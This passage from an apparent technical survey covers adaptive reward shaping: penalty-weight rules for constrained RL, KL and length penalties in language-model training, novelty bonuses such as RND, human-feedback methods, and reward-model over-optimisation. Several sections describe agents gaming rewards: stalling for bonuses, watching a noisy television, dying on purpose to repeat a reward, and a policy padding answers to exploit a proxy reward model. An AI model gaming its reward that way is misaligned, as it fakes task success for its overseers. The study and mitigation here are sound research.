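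λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D)

I is the running sum of C − d, kept at or above 0. D is the latest increase in cost, or 0 if the cost fell. The three K values set the strength of each term. Because D can be positive while the cost is still under the limit, the penalty can rise before a violation.

The experiments used Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals among hazards. In most environments, the standard rule produced oscillations, or overshoots that were slow to settle. Adding the proportional term reduced total violations in all four environments studied in detail, over a wide range of settings, with four runs per setting. On a task with a four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

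Raising the step size of the standard rule a hundredfold also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the robot's returns. The weight swung between extremes so quickly that the robot had little chance to improve at the task. Stooke and colleagues note that earlier convergence proofs assume λ changes more slowly than the policy. An agent trained under that assumption could break the limit many times before the penalty took full effect.

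Two changes help the learner cope with a fast-moving penalty weight, λ. The first is to train separate value estimates for reward and cost, so that a new λ doesn't make the estimates wrong. The second is to divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, which prevents very large changes to the policy. At λ = 9, for example, the reward gets a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9, instead of 1 and 9.

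The right penalty weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times larger, λ has to be ten times larger too, and an adjustment rule with the same settings takes longer to reach that value. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by comparing how strongly the reward and the cost influenced the policy's updates. With this correction, training looked almost the same when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

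According to *CSPO* (2026), the drawback of the three-term rule is that it has more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. The standard and three-term rules are special cases of its formula. The method reduced oscillation in simulation, but the paper leaves tests on real robots to future work.

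### Starting the penalty before the limit

Another way to avoid a sudden jump is to penalise large weights by adding λ²/(2β) to the quantity that the program minimises. For a fixed policy, the best weight is then β(C − d), with a minimum of 0. If β is 0.05 and d is 25, a cost of 26 gives a weight of 0.05 and a cost of 40 gives 0.75.

This rule has no memory, so it can maintain a penalty only while the cost stays over the limit. In the example with delay, it would settle at a weight of 0.5 and a cost of 35. The running sum in the standard rule is meant to remove such lasting violations.

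Yu and colleagues instead start the penalty before the average cost reaches the limit. Their rule computes a plain average of the costs and a weighted average in which episodes with a high return after penalties count for more. The penalty turns on when their sum exceeds the limit. If all episodes cost about the same, this happens when the average cost is roughly half the limit.

In the same example, with β at 0.05 and equal costs across episodes, the rule would settle at a cost of about 20, which is under the limit but sacrifices some reward. With β at 0.028, it would reach exactly 25. Finding that value requires knowing the ideal penalty weight, which is what the program is trying to learn. Yu and colleagues' proof that the rule can reach the best policy also requires knowing that weight, so they chose the settings by experiment.

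They tested the rule on HASARD, a set of safety tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. With the rule, the agent earned a higher average reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost limit. In four of those six, its average cost was also lower.

### Keeping a language model close to its starting point

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward often penalise it for drifting from a reference model, usually the version training started from. The penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) is β times the logarithm of the trained model's probability for that token divided by the reference model's. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6, the reference model gives it 0.3 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. The average of these logarithms over an answer estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence,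 a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target. After each batch, their program computed the relative error, (divergence − target)/target, and limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of that error. If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the program cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. This is the largest increase possible in one update, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

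The rule resembles the one for cost limits, with divergence as the cost. But because the rule multiplies β instead of adding to it, the penalty never falls to exactly 0. The target is also a level to reach, so when divergence is below the target, the penalty weakens and the model can drift further from the reference.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a method for training models to reason at length, drops this penalty because the model has to move far from its starting point.

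### Penalising long answers later in training

Reasoning models write out their work before answering, and during reinforcement learning their answers tend to grow longer. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, discouraged this with a reward based on length. The program samples several answers to the same problem and gives each one a score of

0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

A correct answer gets its length score, while a wrong answer gets the lower of that score and 0. The program multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. For correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the length scores are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5.

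Withholding the bonus from short wrong answers protects accuracy. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the longest correct answer scores higher than the shortest wrong one at any weight below 2. If short wrong answers could also earn the bonus of 0.5, the two would tie at a weight of 1.

The team found in preliminary experiments that the length penalty could slow learning early in training, so they trained without it at first and then applied it at a constant weight. This order makes sense because a model that can't yet solve a problem may need long attempts to find a solution.

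Even at a constant weight, the reward for a given length keeps changing. A correct 2,000-token answer scores 0.25 in the group above. If the model's answers later range from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the same answer scores −0.5. The penalty therefore keeps rewarding shorter answers, whereas a penalty based on a length limit would stop doing so when the average length met the limit.

The team used the length penalty again in a separate phase to produce a model that gives shorter answers. It solved 60.8% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with answers averaging 3,272 tokens. The version that gives long answers solved 77.5%. This phase also cut the maximum answer length, so the difference cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

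*DAPO* tests the effect of adding a penalty that grows by a fixed rule as an answer nears the maximum length. The penalty raised the score on the same competition from 38 to 41. Because the paper added its components one after another, the gain might have been different in another order.

### Learning the weight from the task return

Another method, bilevel optimisation, adjusts a shaping reward according to whether it improves performance on the task. An inner loop trains the policy on the task reward plus the shaping reward, and an outer loop changes the shaping reward to increase the return from the task reward alone.

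Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, gave the shaping reward f a weight z that could differ between states and actions:

r + z(s, a)f(s, a)

The outer loop has to work out how a small change in z would change the policy, and how that would change the task return.

Consider one decision between action A, with a task reward of 1, and action B, with a task reward of 0. A misleading shaping reward adds z to B. The policy picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the agent's preference for A. One step of policy-gradient learning with a step size of 1 changes the preference to

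θ′ = θ + p(1 − p)(1 − z)

Suppose z is 1 and p is 0.5. The actions then look equally good, so the agent learns nothing. But according to the formula, raising z slightly would lower θ′ by 0.25 times the increase, and the task return would fall by 0.25 times the drop in θ′. The gradient of the task return with respect to z is therefore −0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625, so the outer loop lowers z.

The weight z keeps falling past 0. When it reaches −1, the shaping reward penalizes B. The gap between the actions is then 2 instead of the original 1, so the misleading hint now speeds up learning.

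Differentiating through all of training would take too much computation, so Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. They gave the policy the weights as an extra input, traced the weights' effect through only the latest policy update, or kept a running estimate of their effect through all earlier updates.

### Tests with harmful hints

Hu and colleagues tested these methods on cart-pole with 20 runs each. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. In the version with two possible actions, PPO without shaping balanced the pole for about 170 steps. A helpful shaping reward raised this to almost 200, whether the program learned the weights or simply added the shaping reward.

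They then reversed the hint, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it reduced the pole's tilt. Agents that received this reward at full weight did badly throughout. When the agent could vary the force continuously, the method that used the weights as inputs reached about 130 steps. The other two came close to PPO without shaping, which reached about 180. With two actions, they did better than PPO without shaping. The learned weights had become negative, as in the example with actions A and B. Agents that started again with these weights learned faster, and ended with better policies than plain PPO.

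A perfectly reversed hint was relatively easy to correct because it contains as much information as a correct one. A single learned weight for the whole task worked better in this case than separate weights for different states. Separate weights helped when the hint was right for one direction of tilt and wrong for the other. When the shaping rewards were random numbers between −1 and 1, the best of the three methods reached about 170 steps with continuous forces, and all three reached 150 with two actions. The three methods still did better than agents given the random rewards at full weight.

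Bahrpeyma describes several successors. In 2023 Dhawal Gupta and colleagues extended the outer loop from adjusting the weights to adjusting the reward function itself. In 2024 Ma and colleagues replaced the outer loop with a second agent, which watches the first and learns to give it extra rewards that improve the first agent's task return. Both groups report better results than simpler methods, but neither proves that the best policy stays the same.

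*Reward Training Wheels* (2025) uses a teacher program that changes the weights of the extra rewards as the student's abilities develop. It improved on hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and on a physical off-road vehicle. Another 2025 method, by Kwon and colleagues, checks the agent's success rate after each fixed block of episodes and revises its rewards for partial progress if the rate is too low. A proof shows that the agent eventually makes as much progress on the task as possible, but these rewards replace the task reward, so the proof does not guarantee policy invariance.

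### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can write the reward function as a program. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 read a description of a robot task and the simulator's code and wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a policy with each one and measured how well the policy did the task. GPT-4 then received the best reward function with a summary of its training results and wrote 16 revised versions. The system repeated this five times.

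Across 29 simulated tasks, the resulting rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83%, with an average improvement of 52%. Each candidate was used to train a new policy from scratch, so the reward function changed only between training runs. This avoids relying on value estimates and stored rewards from an old reward function, but each revision requires a full set of training runs.

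*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also lets people comment on the robot's behaviour, and the language model revises the code in response. On 13 of 17 object-handling tasks, its rewards worked about as well as expert-written ones or better.

Generated reward code can contain the same faults as hand-written rewards. Bahrpeyma lists loops that an agent can repeat to collect reward, badly scaled terms, and accidental incentives to end or prolong an episode. A language model may also copy assumptions from its examples that don't apply to the task.

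### What a good task return can miss

Selecting rewards by measured task return can catch a fault that lowers the return during the test. If a bonus makes the corridor agent pace back and forth, its task return is 0 and the outer loop will reject the bonus. The outer loop can also catch a hint that merely makes learning too slow, which a proof about potentials can't do, because the loop measures what the agent has learned by the end of training.

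The success rate of each candidate reward has to be measured fairly precisely. If 16 candidates all have a true success rate of 50%, and chance moves each measured rate by about 10 percentage points, the best of the 16 will appear to succeed about 68% of the time. Testing the winner again with new random seeds removes this overestimate.

Tests can also miss rare faults. If a bonus causes a crash in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 100 episodes will show no crash about 90% of the time. Any fault in the task measure also affects the outer loop. If the measure counts captured chess pieces instead of wins, the loop will select rewards that produce more captures.

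Even a perfect measurement shows only that a particular learner, trained for a particular time, ended up with a good policy, which doesn't establish policy invariance. The bonus of 2 per step to the right passes this test in the corridor, even though it would fail if the goal reward were small enough. The outer loop doesn't require the shaping reward to cancel along every path, as differences of potentials do.

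Bahrpeyma suggests restricting what the program may learn to a form that has a guarantee. For example, an outer loop could adjust only a potential, keep it fixed within each episode and give terminal states a potential of 0. But the outer loop could not then use rewards that are not differences of potentials, even if they worked better for the task.

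## Bonuses for novelty that shrink with experience

A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent revisits places, so the agent's own behaviour, rather than a schedule or a test result, determines how its reward changes. Two agents in the same maze can earn different rewards for entering the same room if only one of them has been there before.

### Counting visits

The count-based bonus β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, falls to a tenth of its first value by the hundredth visit. Another common version, β/N, falls to a hundredth by then. N must quadruple to halve the first bonus, but only double to halve the second.

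Counting visits is not useful when there are too many states to list, because the agent visits most of them at most once. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describe pseudo-counts as one solution. A model estimates how often the agent has visited similar states, so a state the agent has never visited can have a count above zero.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

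Curiosity methods reward surprise instead. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation from its current observation and action, and the bonus is the model's squared error. Suppose flipping a switch turns on a lamp, but the model predicts 0 (off) when the correct value is 1 (on). The bonus is then 1. After some practice the model predicts 0.9, and the bonus for flipping the switch falls to 0.01.

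This works only if practice improves the predictions. For example, a television in state 3 of the corridor might show a black frame (0) or a white frame (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every frame, however long the agent watches. If the bonus is eight times the squared error, watching gives 2 per step, or a discounted total of 20 with γ = 0.9. Walking to the goal returns 9, so the agent does best by watching forever.

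*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reproduced this noisy-television problem in a row of eight states with a reward only at the far end. In two states near the start, the agent could take a "watch TV" action that moved it at random between them. The prediction model predicted every other transition correctly after one example, but it was wrong about the television half the time. When the bonus was large enough, a Q-learning agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no task reward.

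A curiosity method that Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017 predicts only the features of the scene that the agent can influence. This excludes a television in the background, but not one that changes channel when the agent presses a button. Another remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for making errors, since predictions about a random screen never improve. Burda and colleagues note that such methods tend to need a lot of computation, which makes them hard to use at scale.

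### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues removed the randomness from the prediction problem. In their method, random network distillation (RND), a target neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has met. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

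Suppose the target outputs 0.8 for a new room and the predictor outputs 0.2. The bonus is the squared difference, 0.6², or 0.36. If each round of training on that room halves the gap, the next two bonuses are 0.09 and about 0.02. The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the predictor can match them only for observations like those it has trained on, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an observation is. The target always gives the same output for a given image, so the bonus for watching a television that flips at random between a few pictures soon shrinks.

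A good enough predictor might learn to copy the target network everywhere, which would remove the bonus for rooms the agent has never seen. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell only as its share of the training examples rose, so ordinary training did not teach the predictors to copy the target on unfamiliar digits.

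The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Earlier methods without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents trained only on the RND bonus, without the game score, consistently found more than half, and one run found 21. With the score added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. To the researchers' knowledge, RND was the first method, as of 2018, to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to its internal state.

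Burda and colleagues got part of the gain in exploration by letting the novelty return continue past "game over", so that an agent would not avoid a risky jump towards a new room merely because death would end its novelty bonuses. They stopped the score return at the end of the game, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat. Combining the two returns required separate value heads. The researchers had expected separate heads to help in any case, because the bonus for the same event changes during training, unlike the score. But a single head did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of the game.

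### When exploring pays more than finishing

Even a bonus that shrinks with every visit can change the best policy. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) work out when an agent gets more reward by stalling. In their task, reaching the goal earns 1, and the nth visit to a square within an episode earns α/n. Turning on the spot counts as another visit.

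An agent next to the goal can finish now or waste a step by turning first. Wasting a step lowers the return by 1 − γ, because the goal reward comes one step later. If γ is 0.995 and α is 0.025, the loss is 0.005, while the bonuses for the second, third and fourth visits to the square are 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063. The agent does best to turn three times before it finishes. If γ is 0.99 and α is 0.005, the loss is 0.01 and the bonus is at most 0.0025, so the agent does best to finish immediately.

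The experiments followed this pattern in a task where an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares in front of it. With the settings under which stalling never earns more reward, agents trained with the bonus took 37.3 steps per episode, and agents without it took 35.9. With the other settings, the bonus taught agents to stall, and they took 62.0 steps. But it also made the task learnable, since agents without it hardly ever reached the goal and averaged 634.8 steps out of a maximum of 640.

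### Does the harm vanish with the bonus?

A novelty bonus sometimes corrects itself, because it fades and leaves only the task reward. Suppose the corridor agent earns 5/√N for entering a state, where N is the number of visits to that state. At first, pacing between two states is worth more than finishing straight away. After 100 visits to every state, no bonus is above 0.5, while each wasted step lowers the return by at least 0.66, so going right everywhere is again the best policy. An agent that still tries every action and updates its estimates will find it.

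In a second experiment, Forbes and colleagues had a Q-learning agent walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 steps away, with an RND bonus that it didn't need. They deliberately made the predictor learn very slowly, in effect conceding that with a faster one the bonus might have dropped to zero and done no lasting harm. The agent took about 4,000 episodes to earn rewards similar to those of the other agents, whereas an agent without any bonus found the best route in about 500.

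The same experiment shows why the reply is incomplete. If a designer had stopped training after 3,000 episodes, the agent would still have been distracted, even if the bonus would eventually have faded. The problem is worse in large tasks. In a game with a million states, reducing every β/√N bonus to a tenth of its initial value takes at least 100 million visits.

Some bonuses never fade. In the key-and-door task, the visit counts restart with each episode, so the agent gets as much bonus for stalling in the last episode as in the first. When Burda and colleagues used RND, they also divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the novelty returns. This can cancel the shrinkage, just as normalisation can cancel a designer's cut to a hint reward.

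Novelty can also be endless. Lidayan and colleagues point out that RND would fail with a television that had infinitely many different channels, since every picture would be new. A milder version occurs in Montezuma's Revenge, where RND agents that have run out of easily found novelty start to seek danger, for example by moving close to the deadly skulls. A plausible reason is that narrow escapes are rare, so they stay unfamiliar for longer.

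Finally, the agent's policy may still favour the behaviour that the bonus rewarded after the bonus is gone. Suppose the policy has come to favour the television so strongly that the agent takes each of the five steps to the goal with a probability of only 0.01. It will then walk straight to the goal about once in ten billion attempts, so it will almost never receive the task reward that would teach it to prefer the goal. An off-policy agent may also keep learning from old bonuses in its replay buffer.

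### Paying the bonus back

One fix is potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), a method by Forbes and colleagues that leaves every bonus unchanged until the last step of the episode and then subtracts them all. Each deduction has to be larger than the bonus it cancels, because discounting gives later rewards less weight.

In a four-step episode with γ at 0.9 and bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.33 on the first three steps, the deduction on the last step is 1/0.9³ + 0.5/0.9² + 0.33/0.9, or about 2.36. Discounted to the start of the episode, the deduction is 1.72, the same as the discounted sum of the three bonuses. Every episode therefore has a total discounted bonus of 0, so no policy gains an advantage. The same holds partway through an episode, because what remains to be deducted for past bonuses, once discounted, doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

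The proof requires that episodes end and that the bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Count-based bonuses and RND meet the second condition, but empowerment, a bonus for being in states from which the agent's actions can have many different effects, generally does not.

A novelty bonus that is later deducted in full can still help, because the agent receives the bonus at once and the deduction much later. The agent therefore explores before it learns that the two cancel out. In an easy task, it may learn this too soon and stop exploring before it has solved the task.

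A large deduction at the end of an episode also makes the last states look bad, and those are often near the goal. A normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus from each step, so that neither the ordinary steps nor the last one is consistently biased.

Generalised reward matching (GRM), from the same paper, lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus, as long as the deductions cancel it exactly once and never come before it. The researchers tested a version that deducts each bonus a fixed number of steps later, or at the end of the episode if sooner. A delay of 0 cancels the bonus immediately, and a very long delay makes the method the same as PBIM. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training in the key-and-door task.

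| Reward during training | Stalling never pays | Stalling pays |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| GRM, 1-step delay | 36.2 | 35.7 |
| GRM, 10-step delay | 37.4 | 37.6 |

PBIM without normalisation never learned the harder version, and normalised PBIM took about 15 steps more than the best methods. Both have the same proof as GRM, but that proof doesn't cover what an agent learns in 10 million steps. The 1-step delay was less dependable than it looks in the table, because it failed completely when α was 0.02 instead of 0.025. The 10-step delay worked in every setting. The paper reports the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, which gives little idea of how much the results would vary between separately trained agents.

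### Changing only the bonuses that mislead

PBIM and GRM cancel every bonus, including those that point the agent in the right direction. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that changes a bonus only when it would reverse a choice that the task reward supports.

The method needs separate value estimates for the task and the bonus. Suppose that under the agent's current policy a state has a task value of 9 and a bonus value of 2, for a combined value of 11. Watching television in that state has a task value of 8.1, which is below 9, so its combined value must stay below 11. If watching earns a bonus of 4 now and later bonuses worth 1, its combined value is 13.1, and the program cuts the immediate bonus by slightly more than 2.1. If the immediate bonus were 1, the combined value would be 10.1, and the program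 would not change it.

The rule does the opposite for actions that are at least as good as the current policy on the task. If going right has a task value of 9.5 and later bonuses worth 0.5, its combined value is only 10, so the program adds a bonus of 1.

ADOPS doesn't require episodes that end, and the bonus may depend on later actions. It also allows the total bonus to differ between policies, which no potential-based method does. However, the proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the learner never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would give another policy that it would prefer under any mixture of the two.

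Accurate estimates matter most early in training. Before the agent has found any task reward, all its task values may be 0, so every action counts as at least as good as the current policy. The rule then lowers no bonuses, and a noisy television keeps its full bonus until the agent has learned that something else is worth more.

### The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge

The 2025 paper compared these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, with PPO as the learner and RND as the bonus. It included PIES, which fades out the extra influence during training and here reduced the RND bonus itself to zero by the halfway point. The variant ADOPES starts with the plain bonus and phases in the ADOPS correction as the value estimates improve. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

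| Method | Runs | Final score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | Never scored |
| GRM, 1-step delay, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, 1-step delay | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, not reported as significant |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

PBIM failed because its deduction at the end of an episode can be too large. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the bonus's discount factor was 0.99, so cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a deduction of more than 10¹⁹ on the last. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of about this size. The agents responded by standing still at every step.

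PIES did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The agent apparently still needed the bonus in this game, so fading it out removed its benefit along with its harm. This is the most direct evidence here on whether gains from a bonus survive its removal.

The evidence for ADOPES is weaker than the evidence against the older methods. All three versions of the new method beat PIES by a wide margin (p < 0.0001), but only ADOPES did significantly better than plain RND (p = 0.038). With three versions tested, that result could easily be luck. The third version, which halved the bonus, learned fastest, which suggests that the standard bonus was too large. Tuning the size of the bonus might therefore produce some of the gain over plain RND.

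### Treating knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues instead ask how valuable exploration is to an ideal learner. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state includes both the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed so far. Learning something therefore moves the agent to a new state, which can be more valuable than the old one.

Their example is a caterpillar on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. A nearby bush provides 150 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and each move between the plants subtracts 5 units. With γ at 0.95, staying on the weed returns 420. Moving to the bush and staying there even if it is empty returns 280 on average. But a caterpillar that checks the bush and comes back if it is empty can expect 600. Many standard algorithms in effect compare only the first two plans, because they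 don't account for learning from what they find. A novelty bonus can make up for this.

The value of a state can be divided into the value of the information the agent has gathered and the value of its physical situation given only what it knew at the start. A good novelty bonus tracks the value of information. A noisy television produces large prediction errors but no useful information, so a bonus for prediction error misleads the agent.

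The framework leads to two guarantees for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. One concerns meta-learning, in which an outer program trains a learning algorithm on many tasks. Adding a difference of such potentials to the reward does not change which learning algorithm is best. Lidayan and colleagues tested this on tasks where the agent had ten pulls to divide between two levers, one that paid out with probability 0.1 and one with probability 0.9. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid out first. Shaping the reward with this potential helped the outer program find a good strategy sooner. Using the same number directly as a bonus produced a strategy that kept pulling that lever even when it was the worse one.

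That result does not cover an ordinary agent learning a policy for a single task. For this case, they prove that the best policy under the shaped reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. One such potential is the number of different levers, out of 100, that the agent has tried. The shaping rewards in an episode cancel except for the potential at the start and the end, and once the potential has almost stopped rising, no choice of policy can change the final potential by much. If the potential counted pictures, an infinite television would let it rise without limit. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the potential takes to settle.

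The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. If the potential has settled at 100 and γ is 0.9, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 at every step, which it could avoid by ending the episode early. When an episode ends early, Lidayan and colleagues therefore add the shaping rewards for the missing steps to the reward for the last step.

The experiment used Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With a plain bonus for distance from the bottom, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. An ordinary potential based on the current distance did no harm but didn't help, possibly because the agent lost reward whenever the car rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance so far, which rolling back can't reduce, led the agent to the goal sooner over ten runs.

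In the eight-state television task, the researchers replaced the curiosity bonus with two potentials. One was a fixed measure of how unfamiliar each state was, and the other was the best accuracy the prediction model had reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. Watching television can't keep raising that accuracy. Over 20 runs, the agent found the reward sooner than without any bonus and did not get stuck. But the task was very small, and the researchers chose both the measure and the transitions by hand.

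They also object to PBIM's deduction at the end of each episode, because what an agent has learned is still useful in the next one. A potential that carries over between episodes accounts for this. However, its guarantee for ordinary agents applies only late in training, while PBIM's applies from the first episode.

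## Feedback from people and learned judges

A trainer's praise often shrinks as the learner improves, much as a novelty bonus shrinks as places become familiar. Someone teaching a dog to sit may praise the first few successes warmly and say nothing once the dog sits every time. The trainer may even start to criticise slow sitting that earned praise a week earlier, although the goal hasn't changed.

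Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue could explain that. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether trainers' feedback can also change from praise to criticism.

### An experiment with a virtual dog

In one experiment, online workers had to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats.

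The researchers had scripted all three of the dog's walks, so the dog didn't learn. The first two walks differed between groups, but on the third every dog took a detour that avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest route. All participants therefore judged the same first step of the third walk.

| First two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
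| The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the step if the dog had previously walked through the green squares and to criticise it otherwise. The first group's feedback differed significantly from that of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner usually does:

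A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a walk through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The table shows the advantage of each route as the dog improves.

| What the dog usually does | Green squares | Detour | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green squares 90%, detour 10% | −0.6 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| Detour 90%, shortest route 10% | −6.4 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| Shortest route 90%, detour 10% | −9.6 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

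In the first row, the dog's usual behaviour is worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so the detour earns 6 − 0.6 = 5.4. Once the dog usually takes the shortest route, the detour earns −3.6, although the values of the routes have not changed. Praise for the shortest route falls from 9.4 to 0.4 because the dog now takes that route routinely.

The formula doesn't fit the experiment exactly. An action the dog always takes has an advantage of 0, but participants whose dog had always taken the detour gave it feedback of −18.3 on average. They may also have been comparing the detour with the shortest route, which the researchers had shown them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour than that it equals the advantage.

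### TAMER and COACH

Human trainers often praise progress without punishing steps backwards. An agent that treats their feedback as an ordinary reward and maximises its sum can therefore learn to go in circles, as the bicycle agent did.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up future feedback, so the trainer's judgement must account for an action's later consequences. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that TAMER assumes the right prediction for an action does not depend on the learner's current policy.

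Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here f is the feedback, α is the step size, and the last term is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so a trainer can stop praising a learned behavior without undoing it.

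The researchers showed the difference with a wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave it many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one more reward for this, it moved forward.

Suppose the quick rewards for staying still had added up to 5, and the prediction for moving forward was 3. TAMER treats the single new reward of 1 as evidence that staying still is worth only 1. If this lowers the prediction for staying still from 5 to 2, moving forward looks better. With COACH, any positive feedback for staying still makes the agent more likely to do it again.

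COACH learned five behaviours on the robot, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER learned three of them. One of the researchers did the training and used strategies that COACH was designed to support, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well other people would do.

The convergence argument for COACH requires feedback that equals the advantage on average, or differs from the action value by the same amount for every action. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally even with advantage feedback (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021). They proposed an episodic version and proved that it converges with feedback based on the policy, the reward or the advantage.

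### Learning from comparisons

Asking people to compare two behaviours removes one source of drift. In the table of advantages, the shortest route scores 4 more than the detour in every row, because the value of the dog's usual behaviour cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other. A trainer whose ratings follow the advantage would therefore always prefer the shortest route.

Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots from such comparisons, and developers of language models do the same in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model R to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer y₀ to answer y₁ is

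P(y₀ preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(R(y₁) − R(y₀)))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first one 73% of the time. If a person chooses the second, training moves the two scores closer together. The prediction depends only on their difference, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

The developers then train the policy to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In iterated RLHF, they collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

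### Why a frozen reward model fails

Suppose the answers in a reward model's training data are between 50 and 200 words long, and the longer ones are usually better because they contain more information. The reward model may learn to favour length, which works within that range. The policy then learns to write 1,000-word answers, which score highly even if most of the text is padding.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, known as over-optimisation. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of them. They then trained policies on a proxy's scores and checked the answers with the gold model.

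The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The table uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 as an illustration.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
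|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.65 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 625 | −0.55 |

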